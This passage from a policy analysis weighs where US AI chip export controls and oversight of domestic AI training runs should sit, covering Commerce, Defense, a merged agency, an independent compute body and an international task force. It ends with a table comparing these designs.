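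Heim and colleagues would put one central authority for this work in Commerce. They argue that "locating both industry opportunity and risk management within the same department" should lead to a balanced and proportionate approach. Commerce also houses NIST, which has technical knowledge, and BIS, which already deals with many of the same companies over chips. Officials who consider both opportunity and risk might notice, for instance, that a rule is very expensive for small developers but barely affects the dangerous training runs.

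This serious argument addresses a weakness of security ministries, which do not bear the losses from sales they prevent. But the paper gives it only a few sentences and doesn't consider that the department might neglect risk when the two goals conflict. The Anthropic order is also evidence against it, since BIS and the testing centre did not work together despite sharing a department.

Heim and colleagues accept that Congress would have to pass a new law even if it chose Commerce, because neither emergency law nor the Defense Production Act provides for continuous checks on American developers. They also see a problem that no choice of department would solve. Some companies, such as Google, build data centres for their own AI and so would be reporting on themselves, which would make outside inspections essential.

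A second argument for keeping export controls at Commerce is the department's role in competing with China. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Modernizing the Department of Commerce for Strategic Competition*, a memo to the president, acknowledges concerns about undue industry influence on export decisions. It still recommends keeping BIS in Commerce and giving the bureau AI tools to spot smuggling, rewards for whistleblowers, and better intelligence from a new unit serving the whole department.

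The memo's plan would also expand the department's sales work, with an accelerator to help American technology firms close deals abroad. It would send out teams of commercial and security experts to support both enforcement and industry. These teams could give inspectors useful contacts, but they could also repeat the firearms case, in which officers recruited the companies they were checking. Anyone adopting the plan would need to bar the same person from both promoting sales to a buyer and inspecting that buyer.

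JD Supra's critique points out that Defense already reviews applications, so a transfer would mainly change who makes the final decision. It suggests that Congress instead make Commerce comply with the 2018 Act.

Congress keeps giving Commerce more to do. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a House bill that would have BIS license foreign companies' use of controlled technology over a network. Many of the lawmakers who complain about the bureau evidently still expect it to run the next set of controls.

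### An international body

Developers can avoid a national office's oversight by moving training runs abroad. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments coordinate rules against money laundering. The task force sets standards, has its members assess one another and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks then scrutinize customers from those countries more closely.

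An international scheme for compute could require countries to make their cloud companies identify large customers and report large training runs. Countries that refused would lose access to advanced chips, an arrangement that Heim and colleagues call a "club approach". It would work only while the United States and its allies controlled the supply of the best chips, and it could reduce their chipmakers' sales. Some governments might also stay out to attract data centres, as low-tax countries attract company headquarters.

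The Gladstone report also calls for international regulation. Belfield's proposal would go further than a task force and include inspectors modelled on those for nuclear material.

The choice of ministry at home matters just as much under these proposals. The Treasury leads the American delegation to the Financial Action Task Force and American officials carry out its standards, so some American department would have to do the same for compute. Export officials would probably decide which countries lost access to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule was a rough attempt at a club of countries, run by one government, and a new president dropped it within four months.

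### How much the objections weigh

The Pentagon has its own interest in AI. In July 2025 it gave four leading developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that it also owns shares in private companies, on a scale that led a Senate committee to propose an oversight board. Commerce has a similar interest, since it arranged the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel.

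The Defense Department is a much better candidate for export licensing than for AI safety. It wants better AI than China has, which is mostly an advantage in controlling chip exports to China. The same interest is a serious drawback in overseeing domestic training runs, because wanting the most capable model quickly gives the department a reason to let a risky run continue, and it can keep the details secret.

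A strong objection to the Commission's design is that a merger would cause delay. When the government combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, its auditors listed the project as high-risk and still found serious management problems more than ten years later. Merging four offices would be far simpler, but BIS has already lost many experienced people, and a long reorganisation could drive out more while chip generations change every year or two.

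Lack of expertise is a weaker objection to a new AI body, because Congress could move existing staff into it. The government also built a respected testing team from scratch in 2023. More money and a stable director would probably help that team more than moving it to another department.

The hardest objection to answer is that a president can overrule any of these designs. A Secretary of Defense would follow the same instructions as a Secretary of Commerce. An independent commission would be somewhat harder to direct, though Trump has already dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

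Congress can constrain a president more firmly by writing the limit into law. The MATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed, would prohibit sales of the most essential chipmaking machines to China and other countries of concern, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. A statutory ban on launching American satellites from China has lasted since 2013. But chips change faster than satellites, so a fixed performance limit soon covers either too much or too little. The H20 showed how easily a company can design a chip that falls just below such a limit.

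Wagner's and Baird's bills, combined with more officers abroad, would be the most worthwhile of the export reforms. They address Commerce's power to delay, which is the power other departments find hardest to challenge, and they could take effect within months. Overseeing domestic training needs a separate law, and the strongest case is for giving that job to an independent body built around the existing testing centre.

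| Design | Licences over security objections | Late or missing rules | Thin enforcement | Controls traded for commercial gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to Defense | Probably fewer | Depends on the secretary | Worse at first, especially on a fifth of the budget | Still possible if the president wants it |
| Merged agency | No outside department left to object | Faster if its head wants the rule | Stronger in time, weaker during the move | Easier if the Treasury, which negotiates with China, is in charge |
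| Reform at Commerce | Little change | Better, if other departments can force a vote | Better, with more officers and faster blacklisting | Little change |
| AI or compute body | No change if BIS keeps export licences | Better for domestic training, with a new law | Could inspect domestic data centres, but not buyers abroad | Less likely for domestic rules, no change for exports |
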